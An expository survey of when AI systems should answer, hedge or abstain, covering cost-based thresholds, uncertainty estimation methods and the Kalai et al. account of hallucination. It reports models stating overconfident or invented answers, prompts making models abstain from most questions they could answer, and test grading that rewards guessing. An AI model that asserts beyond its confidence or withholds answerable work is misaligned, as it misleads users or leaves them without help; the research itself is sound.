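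Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current chatbots can assert, because nobody can sanction them for breaking the norms of assertion. As Williams and Bayne report their view, losing credibility is a sanction only if it is bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to these reports, but they aren't bad for it.

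*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues from respect instead. On its account, people pass on knowledge by cooperating, and a cooperative speaker respects the listener by giving the listener's goals their proper weight. Anyone who receives such respect in a joint project ought to return it. The paper holds that people don't owe this respect to language models, so the models can't be showing it to people and therefore can't assert as people do. The most doubtful step is the claim that passing on knowledge in the human way requires cooperation. Passengers seem to learn about a gate change just as well whether an employee or a computer announces it.

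For a designer, this dispute bears more on who has a reason to respect the threshold than on where to set it. A human expert who overclaims risks her reputation. If a chatbot has no such stake, its developers must build the penalty for error into its training or into the program that releases its answers.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the mistakes. One proposal treats a chatbot as a proxy that asserts on behalf of a person or organisation. Williams and Bayne think this works best where an organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance, as when a police department lets a system issue traffic fines. It is unclear whose assertion a general-purpose chatbot's answer would be. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the proxy account, and concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

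### Setting the bar by cost

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, where L is the penalty for an error. If a system has calibrated confidence *p* in an answer, the expected score for giving it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × L = *p*(1 + L) − L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0, which means when

*p* > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. This is a version of *Chow's rule*, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. For an answer with confidence 0.8, it gives:

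| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (*t*) | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

The evidence is equally good in all three rows, so no single level of confidence is enough for every use. A designer who prefers to start from a threshold *t* can calculate the matching penalty *L* as *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

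Different errors can carry different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for wrongly reporting "malignant" and 99 for wrongly reporting "harmless", because a patient may then go without treatment. The software then needs a probability of 0.75 to report "malignant" and 0.99 to report "harmless". If the probability of malignancy is 0.69, it should report neither and send the scan to a radiologist. If a negative laboratory test then raises the probability that the growth is harmless to 0.82, that is still too low to report "harmless". Evidence that defeats one answer therefore doesn't by itself justify asserting the opposite.

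Abstaining can also be penalized. If it scores −*c* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (L − *c*)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.50. If the game-show contestant loses as many points for silence as for a wrong answer, then *c* = L and the threshold is 0, so she should guess however little she knows. Her case shows that guessing can be sensible under those rules, but it doesn't show that assertion in general needs little evidence.

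An assistant that can easily check an answer, for example with a search tool, should require much more confidence before answering from memory than one that can't. Suppose looking up a birthday deducts 0.1 points and always gives the right date, so that checking scores 0.9. With L = 3, answering from memory beats checking only if 4*p* − 3 > 0.9, or *p* > 0.975.

The hardest part is choosing L, because the same question can come from a user who wants a birthday for a greeting card and one who needs it for a visa application. Knowing how people usually interpret an unqualified statement helps with this choice. If they take it as a claim to knowledge, they are less likely to check it, so an error does more damage than it would if they had taken it as a guess. The evidence for the knowledge norm is therefore a reason to set a higher penalty for wrong unqualified answers.

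### Comparing systems at every threshold

Developers often compare systems before they know how much harm an error will do. They can do this with a *risk-coverage curve*. To draw one, they rank a system's answers by confidence, lower the threshold step by step, and plot the error rate among the answers given, called the *risk*, against coverage. In the earlier example, five answers had scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and those at 0.7 and 0.3 were wrong. The table compares this ranking with a perfect one, in which both wrong answers come last.

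| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with the original scores | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Risk with perfect ranking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

Both curves end at 40% because both rank the same answers. The original scores do worse at 60% coverage because they rank a wrong answer above a right one. Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. Averaging each curve's five points approximates this area, giving 20% for the original scores and 13% for the perfect ranking.

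A single summary number can mislead when two systems' curves of error rate against coverage cross. One system may make fewer errors when it answers 40% of questions but more when it answers 90%, so the choice depends on how many questions the system must answer. Comparing error rates at different coverages can also favour a system simply because it answers less. Moon avoids this by matching the number of abstentions. If a model declines 100 questions, Moon uses a separate confidence score to decline 100 as well, then counts how many correct answers each method discards.

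Chow's rule applies to each answer separately, so the overall accuracy of the answers given is also a poor guide to where a system should stop. With L = 3, a system that answers 60% of questions and is right on 85% of those earns 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.24 points per question. Suppose it lowers its threshold and answers another 10% of the questions, with 65% accuracy on these. Its overall accuracy is now 82%, still above the 75% threshold, but the additional answers lose an average of 0.4 points each, and the total drops to 0.20 points per question.

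### Hedged answers

A system can hedge an answer instead of asserting it outright or withholding it. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) distinguish hedges that express a weak attitude, such as "I think", from those that point to weak evidence, such as "reportedly" or "perhaps". They argue that both weaken a speaker's commitment by conveying that she doesn't know. That would explain why "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" is acceptable but sounds absurd without "I believe". In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk adds that a hedge changes what the hearer is justified in believing and reduces the speaker's responsibility. A system that followed the knowledge norm could therefore still give a useful hedged answer without knowing it to be right.

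The scoring scheme can also include hedged answers. Suppose a hedged answer scores 0.8 instead of 1 when it is right, because the user relies on it a little less, and −1.2 instead of −3 when it is wrong. The expected score for hedging is then 2*p* − 1.2, so the system should abstain below 0.6, hedge between 0.6 and 0.9, and answer without a hedge above 0.9. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected score is 0.4 with a hedge and 0.2 without one. A hedge helps only if it removes a larger share of the harm from wrong answers than of the benefit from right ones. In this example, it removes 60% of the harm and 20% of the benefit.

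A system's hedging has to vary with its confidence, because users would soon ignore the same hedge on every answer. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements that journalists had fact-checked, and compared the wording of its explanations with its internal certainty. People's ratings of how assertive the explanations sounded were only weakly related to that certainty, and when certainty was low, the explanations were far too assertive.

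A calibrated number would be more useful than a vague "I think" because users could apply their own thresholds. If users know that a birth date is 80% likely to be right, someone writing a birthday card can use it, while someone applying for a visa can check the birth certificate. Developers then don't have to guess how the answer will be used.

### What developers ask of their models

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The document also advises models to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, so whether to hedge depends partly on the stakes.

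Ranking the outcomes doesn't determine the thresholds, which depend on how far apart the scores are. If a confident error lost 1.3 points instead of 3 and the other scores stayed the same, the ranking wouldn't change, but hedging would never be the best choice. The system should then answer without hedging when its confidence is above 0.57 and abstain when it is below that.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to role-play or brainstorming that the user has asked for. It also treats excessive caution, such as adding needless caveats, as a real drawback. Neither company's document sets a numerical threshold, so training and the model's judgment in each case determine the trade-off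 between wrong answers and withheld ones.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A system can avoid every error by never answering, and some prompts make models abstain from most questions. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a scoring rule with a threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that limited each reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. When they had to answer, they were right on 35 to 61% of the questions, so abstaining lost most of the right answers they could have given. That loss may be justified, because with L = 3, a model that is right half the time and can't tell which answers are right should abstain from every question. The loss is wasteful only to the extent that the model could have picked out its better answers.

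The harm from withholding an answer also depends on what the user does next. A user who checks a civil register instead loses a minute, but one who turns to a less reliable website may get a worse answer than the one the chatbot withheld. The chatbot's own error rate will look better in either case.

Abstention can also shift errors onto particular groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. Raising the threshold generally improved average accuracy, but it could widen the gaps between groups and even reduce accuracy for some of them. This tended to happen when a classifier had learned a misleading correlation. Few blond people in photographs of celebrities are men, for example, so a classifier can treat being male as evidence against blond hair and be confidently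 wrong about blond men.

An invented example shows how the average can hide this. A classifier sees 100 cases from each of two groups and answers only when its confidence is high:

| | Right without abstaining | Answered after abstaining | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85 of 100 (85%) | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Group B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Both | 145 of 200 (73%) | 80 | 67 (84%) |

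Overall accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, but members of group B get fewer and worse answers, and the gap between the groups grows from 25 points to 45. A stricter threshold can't help group B if the classifier is most confident in its mistakes about that group. Jones and colleagues got better results by first training classifiers to reach similar accuracy across groups without abstaining. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. Developers who rely on abstention should therefore plot a separate risk-coverage curve for each group before choosing a threshold.

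## How is a model's uncertainty estimated?

A threshold is useful only if the system has a confidence score to compare with it. Researchers have developed dozens of ways to produce this score. Some methods use numbers from inside the model, while others involve asking the model about its answer or running it repeatedly and comparing the results.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model can be unsure for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the question or the data and remains however much the model learns. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1/52, and studying the deck won't make the draw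 more predictable. If nobody has checked the deck, it may contain duplicates or jokers, and this epistemic uncertainty shrinks with each card drawn. Open-ended questions belong with the aleatoric cases, because a model that names a different good film each time it is asked may still know a great deal about films.

A single set of probabilities can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 may have learned that the coin is fair or may have learned nothing about it. A common remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions using *entropy*, which measures how spread out probabilities are. Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, in nats, and equals 0 when one outcome is certain. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which measures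 how much the models disagree, counts as epistemic.

| Models' probabilities for heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models give 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half give 0 and half give 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use a case like the second row to show that researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many models still fit the evidence, because only two remain. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bálint Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods.

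The division is even less clear in conversation. What "PGGB" stands for is ambiguous, which looks like aleatoric uncertainty, but a chatbot can resolve it by asking for context. Conversely, missing knowledge starts to look irreducible when a search fails to settle the question. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that what counts as reducible in conversation is subjective.

The classification can also depend on the measuring tool. *Semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, is often used to detect missing knowledge. Yet *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies it as aleatoric because it measures the spread of one model's predictions rather than disagreement among models. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) counted a small model's uncertainty about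 a token as epistemic if a larger model was confident about that token. On this test, a birthday that neither model had learned would count as "aleatoric-like", even though it could be found on a birth certificate. Designers may find it more useful to ask what would reduce the uncertainty, such as a question to the user or a search.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates these probabilities anyway, though many commercial providers don't reveal them. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the score depends on length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.36, while two tokens with a probability of 0.7 each give 0.49, so the longer answer scores lower even though each of its tokens is more probable.

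Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but can hide one uncertain token among many predictable ones. In "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", most tokens are predictable and only the last two can make the answer wrong. Some methods therefore use the least certain token instead. This worked better than averaging in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take both images and text.

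If these scores are systematically too high, *temperature scaling* can often correct them. A program divides every raw score by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. The image classifier described earlier gave dog, wolf and fox shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. With T = 2, its raw scores halve and the shares become about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. If the classifier is right only half the time when its top share is 0.66, the new top share matches its accuracy. Engineers choose T by trying values on examples with known answers. The order of the labels stays the same, so the correction can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

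Temperature scaling also applies the same T to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Manchingal and colleagues show a photograph of a pug that a standard classifier labelled "swing" with 95% confidence. A temperature chosen on ordinary photographs would not single out this label as a mistake.

Further training can also make token probabilities less useful. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions for *Second Guess*, the models became more confident on those tests, and the entropy of their answer tokens no longer helped much in identifying doubtful answers.

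### Asking the model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced two ways to have a model assess itself. In the first, called *P(True)*, the model answers a question, then is shown the question and its answer and asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it gives to the token "True". This takes one more short run of the model. Models judged an answer more accurately when they also saw several other answers they had sampled. The main weakness is that the same model produces and judges the answer, so anything it learned wrongly can affect both the answer and the judgment.

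The second score, *P(IK)* (for "I know"), estimates the probability that the model knows the answer, before it has proposed one. Researchers must train the model to predict this score, which requires access to the model and questions it has already tried. The trained models predicted P(IK) well on familiar kinds of task, but their scores were poorly calibrated on new ones. P(IK) rose when the input included a relevant source text or a hint towards solving a maths problem.

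A user can also ask the model to state its confidence after its answer, for example as "Confidence: 78%". This takes only a few tokens and works with any chatbot. But the model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, and the number may reflect how people tend to express confidence. Even good calibration wouldn't rule this out, because a model could achieve it by imitating a well-calibrated person, as Keeling and Street note.

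Calibration is often poor. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 80.7% of the readable responses stated the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was right, and larger models did not solve the problem. Of all responses, 9.6% contained no readable number.

The wording of a request for a model's confidence greatly affects how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, using two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. When the models reasoned, answered and stated their confidence as one number, the gap averaged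 23 percentage points. It fell to 14 points when they had to list several candidate answers and divide a total probability of 1 among them and "none of the above". A model might then give 0.62 to Paris, 0.18 to London, 0.05 to Berlin and 0.15 to none of them. Converting phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers worked worst, with a gap of 25 points.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Because a model generates its tokens partly at random, a program can run the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. Keeling and Street explain that if "David Fincher" comes back in 40 of 100 runs, "Sofia Coppola" in 35 and "Quentin Tarantino" in 25, researchers infer a confidence of about 40% in Fincher. The compute required grows with the number of runs.

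Counting matching answers works only if the program can identify answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a separate language model trained to assess entailment. "He was born on 3 July" entails "He was born in July" but not the reverse, so the two answers go in different groups.

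Suppose ten samples about Kalai's birthday include "3 July" four times, "July 3rd" three times, "15 June" twice and "1 January" once. By meaning, they form groups of 7, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats.

If the program had treated "3 July" and "July 3rd" as different answers, the entropy would have been 1.28 nats, with the extra 0.48 coming from wording alone. Ten different dates would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 (about 2.30). This calculation uses the number of answers in each group, whereas the original method adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled strings in each group.

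The score describes the question rather than any one answer, so it is 0.80 whether the system states 3 July, which seven samples gave, or 1 January, which only one gave. It also depends on the sampling temperature, since a low temperature makes answers agree more without making them more accurate.

Grouping can also go wrong because the result can depend on the order in which the program compares answers, as Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Suppose the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A program that compares each new answer with the first member of each group gets two groups if it starts with A, and one if it starts with B. Several newer methods avoid strict groups by treating the answers as points in a network, linking them according to how strongly they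 entail one another, and measuring how tightly connected the network is.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested a check that needs only two runs. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with "I don't know" added to the options, and the program keeps the answer only if it stays the same. Across four small models and four tests, this cut wrong answers from 40% of all questions to 20%, but it also discarded some right ones. The models seldom chose "I don't know". On one test, the Qwen model switched 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different answer, so switching to a different answer exposed more errors than choosing the new option did.

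Checks of this kind cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten samples had said 3 July, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as if they had all given the correct date.

### Probes and ensembles

A *probe* estimates uncertainty from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, rather than from its words. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then train a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether each of the model's answers is right. This method requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, but the finished probe adds very little computation per answer.

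In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of token matters a great deal. A model might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", where only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They compared several scores for the model Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 |
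| P(True), version focused on the exact answer | 0.74 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 |

The best probe scored 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessment. For Llama 3-8b-Instruct, the scores were 0.83 and 0.73. In a further experiment, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This improved accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, with the largest gains on questions where the model had shown no tendency to give the right answer.

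But the probes did not transfer well. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than the lowest token score, which needs no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling trivia and recalling facts about films. A probe trained on trivia therefore can't be trusted on medical questions without being tested on them first. The results also count against the idea that these models have a single internal signal for truth.

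An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately, usually from different random starting points. A program averages their predictions and can use their disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. Classifiers trained separately to tell dogs, wolves and foxes apart may label a photograph of a teapot differently, because nothing in their training determined how to label teapots. Repeated samples from one language model don't provide this comparison, since they all come from the same learned parameters.

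Ensembles are expensive because their training and running costs grow in proportion to the number of members. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts them in the highest of three cost classes, with repeated sampling in the middle and token probabilities in the lowest. Engineers can save money by training only a small add-on for each member and sharing the rest of the model, but the members then have more in common. Models trained on the same false statement can all repeat it.

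### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly stable errors affect each method in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers from four models and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they classed the error as self-consistent. They then tested how well each method separated right answers from errors of each type, on trivia and science questions:

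| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy performed best when the model's answers varied and worst when they didn't. When they didn't vary, it scored 0.36, which is worse than chance, because the model repeated its errors more consistently than its right answers. Probes also lost accuracy, but less than the other methods. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Checking whether samples agree may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

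A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues gave one model's answers to another, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with the original probe's. This raised performance on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

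### How the methods compare now

The experiments by Orgad and by Tan used fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are better evidence of how methods fail than of how well they work today. Wang and Zhang provide a more recent comparison, with averages over four models and three sets of open-ended questions:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.70–0.77 |
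| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 |
| Best methods that compare samples by entailment | 0.78 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five samples | 0.79–0.83 |
| Best hybrid methods | 0.82–0.83 |

Semantic entropy is no longer the best way to estimate a model's uncertainty. A well-designed prompt for a single response does as well with less computation, and averaging the model's stated confidence over repeated samples does better than either. But averaging can worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right, because a few stray samples pull its confidence down. On questions about a passage of text, it raised GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 1 percentage point to 11.

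One of the best hybrids, DiNCo, also uses the model's stated confidence in rival answers. Suppose a model gives 3 July and 15 June a confidence of 0.9 each. The two dates can't both be right, so the method divides each confidence by their total of 1.8, which gives 0.5. It then averages this with the agreement among samples. If 70% of the samples give 3 July, the final score for that date is 0.6.

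Ou and colleagues reached a different ranking, with methods that measure how well samples support one another first, the plain probability of the whole answer second, and P(True) and stated confidence third. They tested only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and self-assessment worked better in the larger ones. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, an entailment-based relative of semantic entropy had the best AUROC for 11 of 12 models, but P(True) matched it at the largest scale. Comparing samples therefore seems safer for small models, while asking the model to assess its own answer becomes competitive as models grow.

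The task can matter more than the method used to estimate uncertainty. When Qwen3-1.7B answered school maths problems without showing its working, it got nearly all of them wrong, and 14 of the 16 methods that Ou and colleagues tried scored below 0.5.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for longer tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were correlated, so multiplying the confidence of each step doesn't reliably give the chance that the whole task succeeds. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

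### Can a score register an undercutting defeater?

Most of these methods produce a single number, and a low number doesn't show what is wrong. In the scan example, the negative test and the corrupt image led to almost the same probability, although only the test was evidence that the growth was harmless.

Comparing scores before and after new information arrives can reveal more. Suppose a model reads a web page that gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July, and all ten samples repeat that date. A program then adds either a civil register with a different date or a note that the page is about a namesake, and samples again. If the model responds sensibly, the invented results might look like this:

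| Input | Sampled answers | Share for 3 July | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page only | 10 for 3 July | 1.0 | 0 |
| Page and register | 1 for 3 July, 9 for the register's date | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Page and note about the namesake | 1 for 3 July, 9 spread over five other dates (3, 2, 2, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.70 |

The model's confidence in 3 July falls equally in both cases, but entropy rises much more after the note because the note removes the reason for 3 July without supporting another date. The comparison would fail if the note did not affect the model's answer, or if the model shifted most of its probability to a single wrong date.

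Token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence could also fall after either discovery, but only if the program recomputes them with the new information in the input. They would show that 3 July had become less probable, but not why. An ensemble's disagreement is closer to an undercutting defeater when it shows that an input lies outside what the models learned. If classifiers disagree about a photograph of a teapot, for example, that is a reason to distrust all their labels, whatever the object is.

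P(IK) is also closer, since it concerns whether the model is in a position to answer. The 2022 results show that it rises when the model is given a useful source. It might therefore fall when the model learns that the source is about someone else, but the results don't show this.

The model's written reasoning can also identify the problem. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasoning on maths problems before and after removing information needed to solve them. From this comparison, the researchers collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". Their program stops the model when such phrases become unusually frequent. These phrases can indicate that the grounds for an answer are missing without implying that any particular answer is false. But the researchers chose them by removing information,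 so the phrases may not catch a misleading source.

The labels used to train a probe determine what it measures. One trained on right and wrong answers, like Orgad's, estimates whether an answer is true. Researchers could instead train one to estimate whether the stated grounds support the answer, using examples including some answers that happen to be right for bad reasons. Even a successful probe would show only that the model contains the information, not whether the model uses it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes information that a system contains from information that affects which conclusions it keeps, and both from information that its self-assessment can draw on.

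## Why do language models answer when they do not know?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday even though it was instructed to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues trace errors like this to two stages of a model's development. After pretraining, a model generates plausible falsehoods about facts it had no way to learn. Later training could remove many of them, but developers compare models on tests where guessing has a better expected score than answering "I don't know".

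### From sorting statements to generating them

The argument about pretraining starts with a sorting task. Half the statements in the task are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the job is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, a program can accept a statement when the model's probability for it is above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. Theorem 1 relates mistakes in this task to mistakes in the text the model generates:

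generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and sorting error is the share of the task it gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

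Suppose the only possible statements are the 365 dates on which someone might have been born, and the model never saw the right one, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the program rejects every date. It correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half of the sorting task, so the sorting error is 0.5. Since the program accepts nothing, δ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum generation error of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.9973. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

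The factor of 2 arises because the program's error rate on each half of the task is halved in the overall sorting error. A falsehood that the program wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Suppose the program also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the task. A calibrated model generates rejected statements about 30% of the time. Each valid rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

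Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text. A model trained to a local optimum should already reflect that improvement, provided it is flexible enough to represent it.

The theorem turns a question about hallucination into one about what a classifier can learn. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells anything. Other tasks have a pattern that the model cannot represent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Because it predicts the next word from "out of" alone, it gives "her mind"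 and "his mind" the same probabilities in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Birthdays are hard because there is no pattern to represent.

### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data alone. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that the training text either gives this answer or abstains. The *singleton rate* is the share of the N training examples that answer a question no other example answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

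generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. In a sample of 1,000 birthday statements, suppose 800 repeat the birthdays of a few celebrities and 200 are each about a person who appears only once. Since a fifth of the statements are about people mentioned only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so it will guess the right date about once in 365 attempts.

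The errors need not fall on the facts seen only once in training, since a model could memorise those. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random when it answers any other question. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so no general argument could raise the bound much.

The 20% figure is an approximation for very large datasets. The correction terms reduce the bound to 18% with 100 million training examples and to 8% with 1 million, before subtracting δ.

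Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not fix the problem. The memorising algorithm abstains on unfamiliar questions exactly as often as the training text does, and it still makes these errors. A biographer who writes that nobody knows when a medieval abbess was born is describing the historical record. A model that imitates such sentences learns how often writers say an abbess's birth date is unknown, which is different from learning which birth dates are missing from its own training data.

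This result does not explain well why language models have often invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store titles less well than a database would. If so, invented references would resemble the trigram model's errors rather than errors about birthdays, but the theorem about singletons gives no evidence for this explanation.

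### What the theorems leave open about assistants

Both theorems assume training text without errors, and the version with questions assumes users ask the same mix of questions as in the training text. Dropping either assumption would probably raise the error rate, so these simplifications don't weaken the argument much. The assumption about δ matters more, because later training can make it false.

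A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" never makes an error, even if its training text always gave a date. The program accepts only "I don't know", which has a probability of 1 under the model and 0 under the training distribution, so δ is 1. The lower bound on errors then falls below zero and does not constrain the error rate. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that assistants trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. They also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain.

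This miscalibration is about which texts the model generates. The assistant can still have well-calibrated confidence in its answers, which it needs to abstain on the right questions. The theorems explain why a model fresh from pretraining invents birthdays, but not why DeepSeek-V3 still did so after its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to grading.

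### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the threshold rule with no penalty for errors. A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

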